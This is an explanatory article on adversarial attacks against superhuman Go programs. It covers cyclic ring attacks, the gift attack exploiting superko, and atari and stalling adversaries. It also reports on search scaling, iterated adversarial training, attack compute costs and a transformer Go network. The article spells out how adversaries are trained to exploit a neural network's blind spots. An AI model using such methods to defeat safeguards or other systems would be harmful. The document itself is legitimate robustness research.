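| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo failed to solve the last of the short traps with one million visits but solved it with 2.5 million. So search improves its judgment of rings, and half a million visits is feasible on good hardware. Surprisingly, the short traps were no easier than the rest. Three moves is not deep for a search of 100,000 visits, so depth can't be the whole explanation. The policy output is probably steering the search away from the moves that matter.

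These ten positions came from games against an older adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. In 25 of the older adversary's wins, an average of 6.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4, and no trap was shorter than five moves. Part of this difference could come from looking only at wins, since KataGo probably escapes the more obvious traps, but Wang and colleagues think the effect is small because the adversary wins most of its games.

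The adversary's training history fits this explanation. About 40% of the way through training, its victims could usually still save their stones up to the move before the capture, and it won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It began to win consistently against that much search only near the end of training, when victims had to see its traps more moves ahead to escape them.

Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. They conclude that more search improves robustness but won't solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

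### What the rate leaves out

Inference-compute robustness measures how fast the win rate rises with more inference compute, not how high it is. A program that beats an adversary in every game at every compute setting scores zero, the same as a program that always loses. Taken literally, the overall measure, which is the slowest rise across a set of adversaries, is also zero for every good program. Any reasonable set includes some hopeless adversaries, such as one that plays at random, and a good program's win rate against them is already 100% and can't rise. The definition makes sense only for adversaries that win a substantial share of games to begin with.

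The curve's starting point also matters, because a win rate can't go above 100%. A program that improves from 50% to 95% gains 45 percentage points, and one that improves from 95% to 99.7% gains fewer than five, but both gain about 500 Elo points.

Even in Elo, the rate at which search helps doesn't show how often the victim still loses. The cyclic adversary's lead over KataGo fell from about 620 points to about 160, or roughly 135 points per tenfold increase in search. If KataGo's gains against its copy slowed to the chess program's 137 points, the two rates would be nearly the same. Yet at ten million visits the copy would win 6% or 7% of games and the adversary 72%. Tseng and colleagues' plots show this difference because they include the height of each curve as well as its slope. A more useful measure might be the amount of search the victim needs to win, say, 95% of its games.

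A deeper problem is that the victim usually gets more search while the adversary stays the same. The cyclic adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching, so it loses some games through its own mistakes. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those losses it had a winning position but let the ring escape.

Wang and colleagues returned to those five positions and had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. The adversary found the right move in three of them when it simulated 100 visits for each of KataGo's replies, and in all five when it simulated 100,000. Winning those games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 88% or 92%, respectively. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, a small fraction of the million that KataGo was using.

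So the measured win rate partly reflects how poorly the adversary performs against a stronger victim, and retraining it against deeper search might make the rate fall more slowly as the victim searches more. The effect is hard to predict, though. Tseng and colleagues trained several adversaries against victims using at most 512 visits, and some still won many games at 65,536 visits while others almost stopped winning by 4,096.

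### Searching harder where the network is unsure

In all these experiments, KataGo had the same search budget for every move, which is wasteful if only one move in the game is critical. A game with 150 KataGo moves takes 240,000 visits at 1,600 per move and 75 million at 500,000 per move. A program that could detect the dangerous position could use 500,000 visits there and 1,600 on every other move, for a total of about 740,000.

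To search its way out of an unfamiliar position, the program would have to recognize that the position is unfamiliar. KataGo's win estimate is little help with this. The estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 of one game, but it often shows no sign of trouble until the ring of stones is one move from capture.

Another approach is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attach such an estimate to each value and pass both up the search tree, so that the program can tell when its opinion of a move rests on guesses. Their program solved versions of Deep Sea, a task where rewards are very hard to find, much faster than an equivalent program that didn't use search to estimate uncertainty. But they used uncertainty to encourage exploration during learning, and didn't test whether it exposes traps. (In language-model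 reasoning, *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) similarly spends extra evaluation on promising steps that seem unfamiliar.)

KataGo already accounts for uncertainty to some extent. Tseng and colleagues ran their victims with an option that gives less weight to evaluations the network predicts will be inaccurate, and the victims still lost. A network that learned from self-play how often it is wrong may be as mistaken about its own reliability as it is about the position when self-play rarely produces positions of that kind.

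*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) argues that resolving an uncertain position is worthwhile only if doing so could change the move the program finally chooses. A single step of search that can't change the move by itself may still be worth taking because it makes a useful later step possible. In the ring, for example, the program learns nothing from looking at White's first attacking move until it has also looked at the second and third.

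Two recent projects have looked at how to divide up search in real games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* studied this for training its chess program, and tested one approach inspired by KataGo's mix of fast and full searches. Several plausible optimizations improved a local measure without improving the training process as a whole, so a method that looks better on its own may not produce a stronger player. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) trained a separate network to decide how long to plan in Speed Hex, a version of Hex on an 11x11 board where each player has 300 ticks of clock time for the whole game. Training this network against opponents with fixed budgets gradually damaged its ability to adapt to new ones, and switching to self-play solved the problem. But self-play has a drawback for robustness, because the network learns to slow down in the positions that self-play produces.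 Neither project tested its program against an adversary trained to exploit it.

Even a perfect alarm might not be enough if it only triggered a longer search. Wang and colleagues did this by hand when they gave KataGo a billion visits at its last chance to win, and it still got all five positions wrong. KataGo would also have to search differently, for example by giving more visits to moves that the policy output ranks low. Its developers do something similar for their opening books when they ban the top-ranked move and search again. That could help with the policy's mistakes, but the value output would still rate the ring as safe until the search got close to the capture.

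### Learning during play

A program could also update its network while it plays, so that the search stops relying on the same faulty judgments. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) do this for games with hidden information, such as poker, in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*. Their program starts from a strategy it prepared in advance, called a blueprint, and trains further from the situation it has reached. This often improved its play substantially, in both small and large games.

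Changing a strategy in the middle of a game can also make it easier to exploit. Earlier methods guarded against this by solving a modified version of the rest of the game, called a gadget game. They had to build the gadget game in full, which limited how large the rest of the game could be. Kubicek and colleagues remove this limit by training on the gadget game without building all of it. They also prove that, for one family of learning algorithms, the damage from extra training is limited even without a gadget game.

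Nobody seems to have tried this on Go's ring problem, and it might not work. If the extra training consisted of self-play from the current position, both sides would start out misjudging the ring in the same way, and White might never try to capture it. The program would have to find the attack by chance before it could learn from it.

Learning between games avoids this difficulty because the program has already encountered the capture. Tseng and colleagues suggest continually updating the victim while an adversary is trying to learn an exploit. An attacker could then no longer assume that the victim's network stays fixed, or count on a winning game working twice. But anyone who had downloaded the program could still train against a frozen copy, and the updated version would have to recognize the resulting attack the first time it appeared.

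## Does training on known attacks stop new ones?

The most direct way to fix a weakness is to train the program against the attack, a method called adversarial training. KataGo's developers have done this for the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version. Both produced networks that rarely lose to the adversaries they trained on. But researchers then trained new adversaries that beat these networks, nearly always by capturing another kind of ring.

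These are adaptive attacks, which the attacker develops against the already defended program. They are a fairer test than old attacks because anyone who can download the defended network can develop new attacks against it.

### Starting games from ring positions

Self-play rarely produces rings, so KataGo's developers added them by hand. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. As people online found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. They use the same technique for other blind spots. About 14% of self-play games start from positions that would otherwise rarely come up, such as a notoriously difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger.

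The network plays both sides of these games as usual, but each game starts from a position where the attack is already under way. The capture is then probably few enough moves away for the search to find it, and the game's result trains the value output to rate the ring as unsafe.

Training on known attacks worked against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using search. The undefended 2022 network had lost every game it played against the adversary without search.

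Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but they were now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

Tseng and colleagues tested two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. They estimate that these had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this defensive training, respectively, as the May 2023 network.

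### The gift attack

To look for attacks that didn't depend on rings, Tseng and colleagues started with a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build them. They trained it for about 1,700 GPU-days against the December 2023 network, gradually raising the network's search from 4 visits to 512. The new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, eight times as many as this network needs for superhuman play.

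The adversary wins by getting KataGo to give it two stones for nothing in return. The table tracks three neighboring points on the board. The left and middle points form a pocket inside one of the adversary's groups that should be dead, and the right point is where the pocket opens onto KataGo's stones.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | victim | empty |
| Victim adds a stone | victim | victim | empty |
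| Adversary captures both | empty | empty | adversary |
| Victim tries to recapture | empty | victim | empty |

The last row is the same as the first. If nothing else on the board has changed, the superko rule forbids the recapture, so the victim has to play elsewhere. The adversary then fills the middle point, which turns the left point into an eye. If that is the group's second eye, the group is alive.

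A human would not offer the gift. Playing on the right point instead connects the victim's stone to the rest of its stones, and the adversary's group stays dead. Even without superko, the gift would gain nothing, because the recapture only restores the earlier position.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, goes through one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206, it offered two stones where this did no harm, and did so several more times. At move 263, the adversary made an eye for its group at the top of the board, so that another such offer there would bring the group to life. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and was still ahead, but a similar one on the left at move 366 lost the game.

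The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network has an input that marks the moves they forbid. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, a KataGo developer suggested that the network had probably overgeneralized from harmless cases. The same shape comes up fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the exact superko rule almost never affects who is winning. The developer found that the network's raw outputs for gift positions didn't change with the superko rule.

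The damage follows within two or three moves, so more search usually reveals it, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Older networks probably had the same weakness, since KataGo's developer found that they also misjudged the gift positions. The gift adversary still won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, so it seems to have learned to set up the position only against the network it trained on.

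### Two more ring attacks

Attacks using rings also still worked. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had been fine-tuned against the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out. This "continuous" adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The new adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary's rings had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's defensive training left fewer kinds of ring that worked, so the adversary had to be more precise.

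In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to its training. By the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. KataGo also learned to beat the continuous adversary faster than it had learned to beat the original adversary.

The researchers then trained the May 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 56% when it used 65,536, about a thousand times the search this network needs for superhuman play. The adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped, because games against a victim with that much search had come to require too much compute. They call it the "big" adversary because it builds larger, more oblong rings.

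As with the original attack, a person could have stopped both of these by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

The big adversary needed about a quarter as much new training as the continuous one, and it did better even though the network it attacked had more defensive training. The later network was not necessarily easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve, and that its long series of opponents slowed it down. The big adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits without training against it, so the continuous adversary's 27% had understated how vulnerable that network was.

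### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's defense depends on people to collect positions, and those positions are a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest adversary until its win rate leveled off, then trained the adversary against the improved network.

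While the network was training, 18% of its games were against a frozen copy of the adversary. The other 82% were ordinary self-play, which was there to preserve its general strength. The network learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so about 90% of the data for the policy output came from self-play:

$$\frac{2 \times 82}{2 \times 82 + 18} \approx 0.90$$

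The researchers chose this share after trying others. When self-play made up 80% of the data or less, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and at 95% or more it learned more slowly to beat the adversary.

In each round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, though, even against opponents that play Go badly. The final network could still beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, probably because the data from all previous rounds stayed in its training set.

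The adversaries kept capturing rings, but they changed how they built them. In the first round, the adversary placed a small living group inside the ring and got the victim to give the ring an eye. In the second, the inner group was very large. From the fourth round to the sixth, the adversary marked out its own territory first, then let the victim invade and cut off the stones that ended up inside the ring. In the seventh and eighth rounds, the inner group contained kos, places where the players can capture and recapture a single stone. The last adversary built a diamond of four stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

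Tseng and colleagues say that a human who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat the others, and the move that saves the ring is as easy to find as before. The network's defenses against one attack did not transfer as well to the others.

Some rounds gave the network little to learn from. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the victim had 16 visits or more, and they never trained against a victim with more than 32. The last adversary beat the networks from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries' poor results don't show that those networks were robust. The weaker adversaries had probably gotten stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked.

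The network never trained against the ninth adversary, which was reserved for testing the final defense. Although this adversary trained only against victims with up to 512 visits, it won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

### Fresh attacks on the final network

The ninth adversary had an advantage because it had practiced against the network from every round. An outside attacker would probably have only the final version. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that never played against the intermediate networks.

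The first started from the same early adversary as the gift attack. It is called the "atari" adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, one move from capture. It gets the victim to build a ring that contains several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of those points, the owner can play on the other.

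That reply loses the game. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, gives an example in which the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring, then threatened to split the joints at move 217. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, using up the ring's liberties each time. At move 222, a human would have captured one of the many stones in atari. The victim made a fatal mistake instead, and the adversary captured everything with its next move.

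The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other fresh adversary, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It is called the "stalling" adversary because it passes for its first few moves. When it does this as Black, White could win immediately by passing too, since the board is empty and White has the komi, but a default setting stops KataGo from doing so. Turning off that setting defeats the adversary when it plays Black, though the researchers expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different ring attack.

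It isn't clear what the passes achieve. KataGo's network sees only the last five moves, so it soon has no direct record of them. *Iterated adversarial training* suggests that the passes might make positions unfamiliar by leaving fewer stones on the board than usual. They might also suit the adversary's tendency to build long groups near the edge. These groups leave many small but useful moves, which could draw the victim's search away from the ring while the ring is in danger.

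Both fresh adversaries stopped improving before they could beat the network at high visit counts, even though the ninth adversary shows that ring attacks can work at that level.

### What the attacks cost

All the adversaries used 600 visits per move. The last column gives the compute used to train each adversary as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
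|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
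| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The 26% figure needs some unpacking. The ninth adversary's total is 7,337 GPU-days, made up of 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary and 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack training. The final network's total is 28,296 GPU-days:

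| Part of the final network's total | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Training the original 2022 network | 21,681 |
| Training the original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Training the adversaries in rounds one to eight | 4,110 |
| Training the network in all nine rounds | 282 |

The original adversary and those from the first eight rounds therefore count toward both the defender's total and the ninth adversary's, because the defender needed them as training opponents and the ninth adversary is descended from them. The ninth adversary's share rises to 33% if we count only the training of the victim's own network, and falls to 3.6% if we compare the 1,005 GPU-days of the last attack round with the network's full total.

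The atari adversary's 5% is easier to interpret. Training that adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, including the training of the early adversary it started from, and an outside attacker could have done the same work. The stalling adversary's total was 2,434 GPU-days, but only 211 of those were new.

The defenses seem to have made attacks require more compute. Training an adversary to win at least half its games at 4,096 visits took at most 750 GPU-days for the undefended network. The lowest totals in these experiments were 3,671 GPU-days for the May 2024 network, 4,476 for the December 2023 network and 7,337 for the network that went through nine rounds, or about five to ten times as much. But these figures are only upper limits, and they include the compute used to train every earlier adversary in the chain.

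Across the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 5,114 GPU-days training adversaries and 282 training the network to beat them, a ratio of 18 to 1. Training against a known attack therefore takes relatively little computing. But a defender who wants to fix weaknesses before anybody exploits them has to find them first, and an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

The defended network also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The defended network was still clearly superhuman, with an estimated rating of 5,017. The games against adversaries may not be the only reason it became weaker, because Tseng and colleagues also simplified the self-play training, for example by using a single set of rules and leaving out handicap games. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger while they trained on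 ring positions, but those positions made up a much smaller share of their games.

### How much extra search helps

Extra search helps the defended networks more than it helped the undefended one. The original adversary's win rate against the undefended network fell by only 7 or 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in visits. Between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, the corresponding drop was about 14 points for the ninth-round adversary, 16 for the big adversary and 32 for the continuous one. Increasing visits from 512 to 4,096 prevented nearly all the losses to the atari and stalling adversaries.

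These figures cover different ranges of search, so are only roughly comparable. Measured by inference-compute robustness, the defended networks do fairly well against the gift and atari adversaries and badly against the strongest ring attacks. At 4,096 visits, KataGo would be safe from some of these adversaries, but the big adversary would still win three games out of four.

### Which attacks a person could repeat

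Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten the undefended KataGo, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy their attacks without a computer's help. He played against the December 2023 network each time.

The gift attack worked when KataGo had one visit per move. It was easy to get KataGo to offer a gift, but Pelrine had to keep the score close enough for the gift to matter. In the game he won, he prepared three places where KataGo could make the mistake. He also avoided leaving KataGo any strong threats, because an exchange of moves elsewhere changes the board and makes the forbidden recapture legal. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo has to search the area enough to consider the gift but not enough to see what follows, and that a human can't precisely control how much it searches there.

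The continuous adversary was the hardest to copy. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat KataGo at 512 visits. In those attempts he built the right shapes, but KataGo responded to the danger in time. He won by disguising the last threat. His move filled one of the ring's liberties and also threatened to cut off a valuable group of stones attached to the ring, so it looked natural even apart from the attack on the ring. KataGo gave up those stones and could still have saved the ring, but it played elsewhere. It also got the critical move wrong at 4,096 visits. The adversary doesn't seem to use this trick, so Pelrine may have missed part of how its attack works.

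The big adversary's attack was much easier for a person to copy, because making a ring bigger is a simple goal. Pelrine won against KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He made a large ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo had to see the danger many moves ahead to escape. This attack had also needed the least new training.

Tseng and colleagues do not report any attempts by people to copy the attacks on the network from the nine-round experiment. But both defenses fail the test of human robustness whether or not a person can carry out the attacks, because simple moves would have stopped them.

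### Would a larger collection be enough?

Tseng and colleagues see some hope in how little computing it takes to defend against a fixed attack. If a network can learn to beat each adversary in about 31 GPU-days without forgetting how to beat earlier ones, training on a large enough collection might eventually leave nothing to exploit. The obstacle would then be the computing needed to find attacks, and they suggest looking for methods that produce a variety of adversaries with less of it.

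The KataGo developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* gave a reason to doubt that training on known attacks would be enough. Rings vary in many ways that affect the fight. They can be large or small and have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled, the surrounding groups can have more or fewer liberties, and there may be kos or even another ring inside the first. Even ten yes-or-no features would allow 1,024 combinations. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Once an adversary finds one or two kinds of ring that work, it can keep winning without finding the rest, so each round of training may fix only a small part of the problem.

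There is some evidence that the protection extends beyond the rings in training. The continuous adversary did progressively worse against the networks from the first four rounds, although those networks had never trained against it, and it won only 5% of games against the final network. Later attacks also seem to have needed more compute. The adversary took 238 GPU-days to advance to victims with 1,024 visits in the first round, but 1,005 GPU-days to reach victims with 512 visits in the ninth. The rounds aren't directly comparable, because the researchers changed several settings along the way, including one that made the victim play more strongly during the adversary's training.

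But protection against the continuous adversary stopped improving after the fourth round. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without ever training against it. That network had trained on ring positions for a year, so its defenses must have missed rings quite different from the ones it later lost to. A training collection of only rings would also have left out the gift attack.

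On balance, the results so far fit the developer's explanation better. They don't rule out that training on a larger collection of attacks would work, because nine adversaries descended from one another, three of them weak, are a small and narrow sample. At the average for the nine rounds, finding a hundred attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, or 2.6 times the computing used to train the 2022 network, which is a lot but possible. Whether it worked would depend on how many kinds of ring the network has to see before it learns a method as general as counting liberties, which works for all of them. To find out, researchers could train networks on increasingly large collections and use the same amount of computing for a new attack against each. The nine-round experiment doesn't settle this, because the effort put into the attacks varied so much between rounds.

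### Networks released since May 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. Its developers began releasing larger networks in May 2024, and the project started using a still larger one for self-play in April 2026. Version 1.17.0, announced on KataGo's training website in July 2026, was the first official release to support transformer networks, which use a different architecture. According to the website, these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models.

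Nobody seems to have published an adversary trained against any of these networks. They may have become harder to exploit, but their greater strength in ordinary games is little evidence of that. Testing them would take some programming. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger networks of May 2024 because their attack software ran on a modified older version of KataGo, which they would have had to update first.

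## Is the network's architecture to blame?

Almost every strong Go program tested so far misjudges rings, even though different teams trained them separately. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the programs vulnerable to cyclic attacks all use a convolutional neural network. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested how such a network could come to make this mistake. Tseng and colleagues then trained a Go program with a different kind of network, and a cyclic attack beat it too.

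### Counting around a ring

A convolutional network keeps a set of numbers for every point on the board. A typical layer updates the numbers at a point using only the numbers at that point and its eight neighbors, so information moves one point per layer.

The network could count a large group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. Suppose the numbers at one stone already reflect three liberties to its east, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north. The next layer can then record, at the stone to its west, that four liberties lie to the east.

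This works for a group that branches but never loops, because only one route connects any two stones. A liberty that touches two stones of the group needs a correction. A ring has two routes between any two stones, and a count that has gone all the way around can go around again.

```
W W W . W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W . W B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

Black's ring has one liberty, the empty point at the top. Suppose each layer passes counts along the ring in both directions, but never straight back the way they came. The table gives the total that would build up at the middle stone of the ring's bottom side, which is eight steps from the liberty in either direction. The last column is for the same position with a white stone at the ring's top left corner, which breaks the ring but keeps the inner white group surrounded.

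| Layers | Liberties counted, closed ring | Liberties counted, broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 |

The correct answer is one in every case. To get that answer for the closed ring, the network would have to keep track of what it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity and is harder to learn. Programmers make a similar mistake when their code follows connections between points without recording which points it has visited.

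Wu thinks self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years.

### Liberties or eyes?

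Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. In many of them, the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even when the inner group stayed surrounded and the other tactically important features stayed the same. This was true whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group. This is good evidence that the closed shape causes the error, but it doesn't show what the network is counting.

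The network probably doesn't count liberties literally. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a post about the internals of Leela Zero, mentions that KataGo's network receives the number of liberties as part of its input. In a reply, Wu said he would expect a network to track something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent has to make a preparatory move before filling the last liberty.

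Wu also believes that networks miscount eyes in the same way, and recommends studying eyes first. Overcounting a group's liberties would not always make it look safe, because a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and its attackers are safe. But a group with two eyes is alive regardless of what surrounds it. If the network counted a ring's single eye once from each direction, it would get two eyes and rate the ring as almost certainly safe. That would fit KataGo's predictions, which stay above 99% confidence in a win until just before the capture.

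In 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. He sounds less sure of the details in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, where he says that people don't entirely know why networks make this mistake. He also gives another example of a local rule that fails on loops. Players usually call an eye false, meaning it won't help the group live, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a shape called a two-headed dragon, the group loops around and connects to itself another way, so two eyes that look false can keep it alive.

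But that rule would make the network underestimate a ring, and the cyclic attack depends on the network overestimating one. The example supports the general idea that local rules fail on loops, but it doesn't explain this error.

KataGo's network can also combine information from the whole board in a single layer. This was one of Wu's first improvements on AlphaZero, and it made the network much stronger. Combining information this way helps with questions such as who is ahead, but it may not help much with rings if the result is only a summary of the board, since a summary doesn't show which stones connect to which.

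A network can also be too shallow. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that one network with only six blocks has too few layers to take in the whole board at once, and may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger, which it says already give Go networks in general some trouble. The 2022 KataGo network had 40 blocks and still misjudged rings, so its problem wasn't simply that information couldn't cross the ring.

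### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26 in a few channels, each of which holds one number for each point on the board, like a map of some feature. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

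They then ran a later KataGo network, which had trained on ring positions, on the position with the closed ring. Its activations differed from the 2022 network's at the same channels, and training on rings had roughly the same effect there as breaking the ring.

The channels therefore seem connected with the mistake. They might carry a judgment that the group is safe, which the closed ring wrongly triggers. But the comparison would look much the same whether the network overcounts liberties, overcounts eyes or does something else.

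The Leela Zero post studied ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome can depend on a stone far away. It traced which parts of the network affected the judgment of ladders by changing activations and observing the output. One channel, very early in the network, was overwhelmingly important. If replacing the layer-26 activations in the same way made KataGo defend its ring, that would be much stronger evidence than a difference between two positions.

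Leela Zero is also better suited to testing for literal miscounting, because its input contains only the stones, recent moves and whose turn it is. Wu pointed to known positions where it fails to detect that a large group is in atari. He concluded that such networks learn layers of rules of thumb that nearly always work, instead of a correct general method.

### A Go program without convolutions

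Before anyone had tried a transformer, Wu said he had no idea whether one would handle rings better. Transformers, the kind of network behind most modern language models, use a mechanism called attention in each layer. Attention lets every part of the input draw information directly from every other part, so a transformer doesn't have to relay counts from one neighbor to the next.

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs and output layers but replaced the convolutional layers in between with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. It divides the board into squares of two by two points, so a 19x19 board, padded to 20x20, becomes 100 squares. The final network had 16 layers and about 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million in the 2022 KataGo network.

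The team trained the transformer only on games that it or its smaller predecessors had played. If it had learned by imitating KataGo instead, it might have copied KataGo's mistake about rings. Training started with a 4-layer network and moved on to 8 and then 16 layers, and each larger network first learned from the smaller ones' games. The whole process took 563 GPU-days.

The transformer was strong but inefficient. At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached. At 65,536 visits, it was 3,974, slightly above that record. KataGo's December 2023 network reached a similar rating with 64 visits. The transformer also played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, where it reached ninth place, and won two of three games against professionals.

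The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, about the same rate as against ELF OpenGo. The adversary is such a weak player that even this low rate suggests the transformer had the same weakness.

Further training made the attack far more effective. The researchers trained the original adversary against the transformer while increasing the transformer's search from 1 visit to 2,048. The new adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum it had faced in training. It tended to build small groups inside the ring and leave little open space on the board, and a human expert could copy the attack.

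The attack's total computing, 467% of the transformer's, is a poor measure of robustness because the transformer trained so briefly and the total includes all the computing already used for the original adversary. The new training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of what the transformer used. That is more than the 293 GPU-days of new training for the big adversary against KataGo's May 2024 network, but less than the 1,098 for the continuous adversary against the December 2023 network. These figures are not evidence that changing the architecture made an attack much harder to find.

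### Was the transformer a fair test?

Having only 16 layers doesn't seem to be the main reason the transformer is vulnerable. Attention lets it see the whole board, but working out which stones belong to the same group may take more steps than 16 layers allow. If that were the main problem, the transformer should do noticeably better on small boards, where there is less to work out. But the adversary still beat it on 13x13 boards, which are not much larger than the 12x12 boards on which the original attack starts to work against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11x11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another architecture, would solve the problem.

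To check whether the new adversary exploits a weakness specific to transformers, the researchers trained a small convolutional network for 121 GPU-days, using similar self-play settings. It was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer and was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the 16-layer one.

The convolutional network and the transformer both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger during training, but the convolutional network did so at a lower level of play. The transformer may therefore be slightly more robust at equal strength.

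The weakness also appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of going away. Whenever the researchers switched to a larger network with random weights, the adversary's win rate dropped, then rose quickly while the new network was still learning from its predecessor's games. The new network apparently learned the mistake from those games alone. This is what you would expect if the games contained too few rings to correct a rule that works everywhere else.

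These results show that convolutional networks aren't the only ones with this weakness. Wu could still be right about how KataGo makes the mistake, because the two kinds of network could go wrong in different ways. Tseng and colleagues think a shared cause is more likely, and suspect either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally.

### A network that mixes both designs

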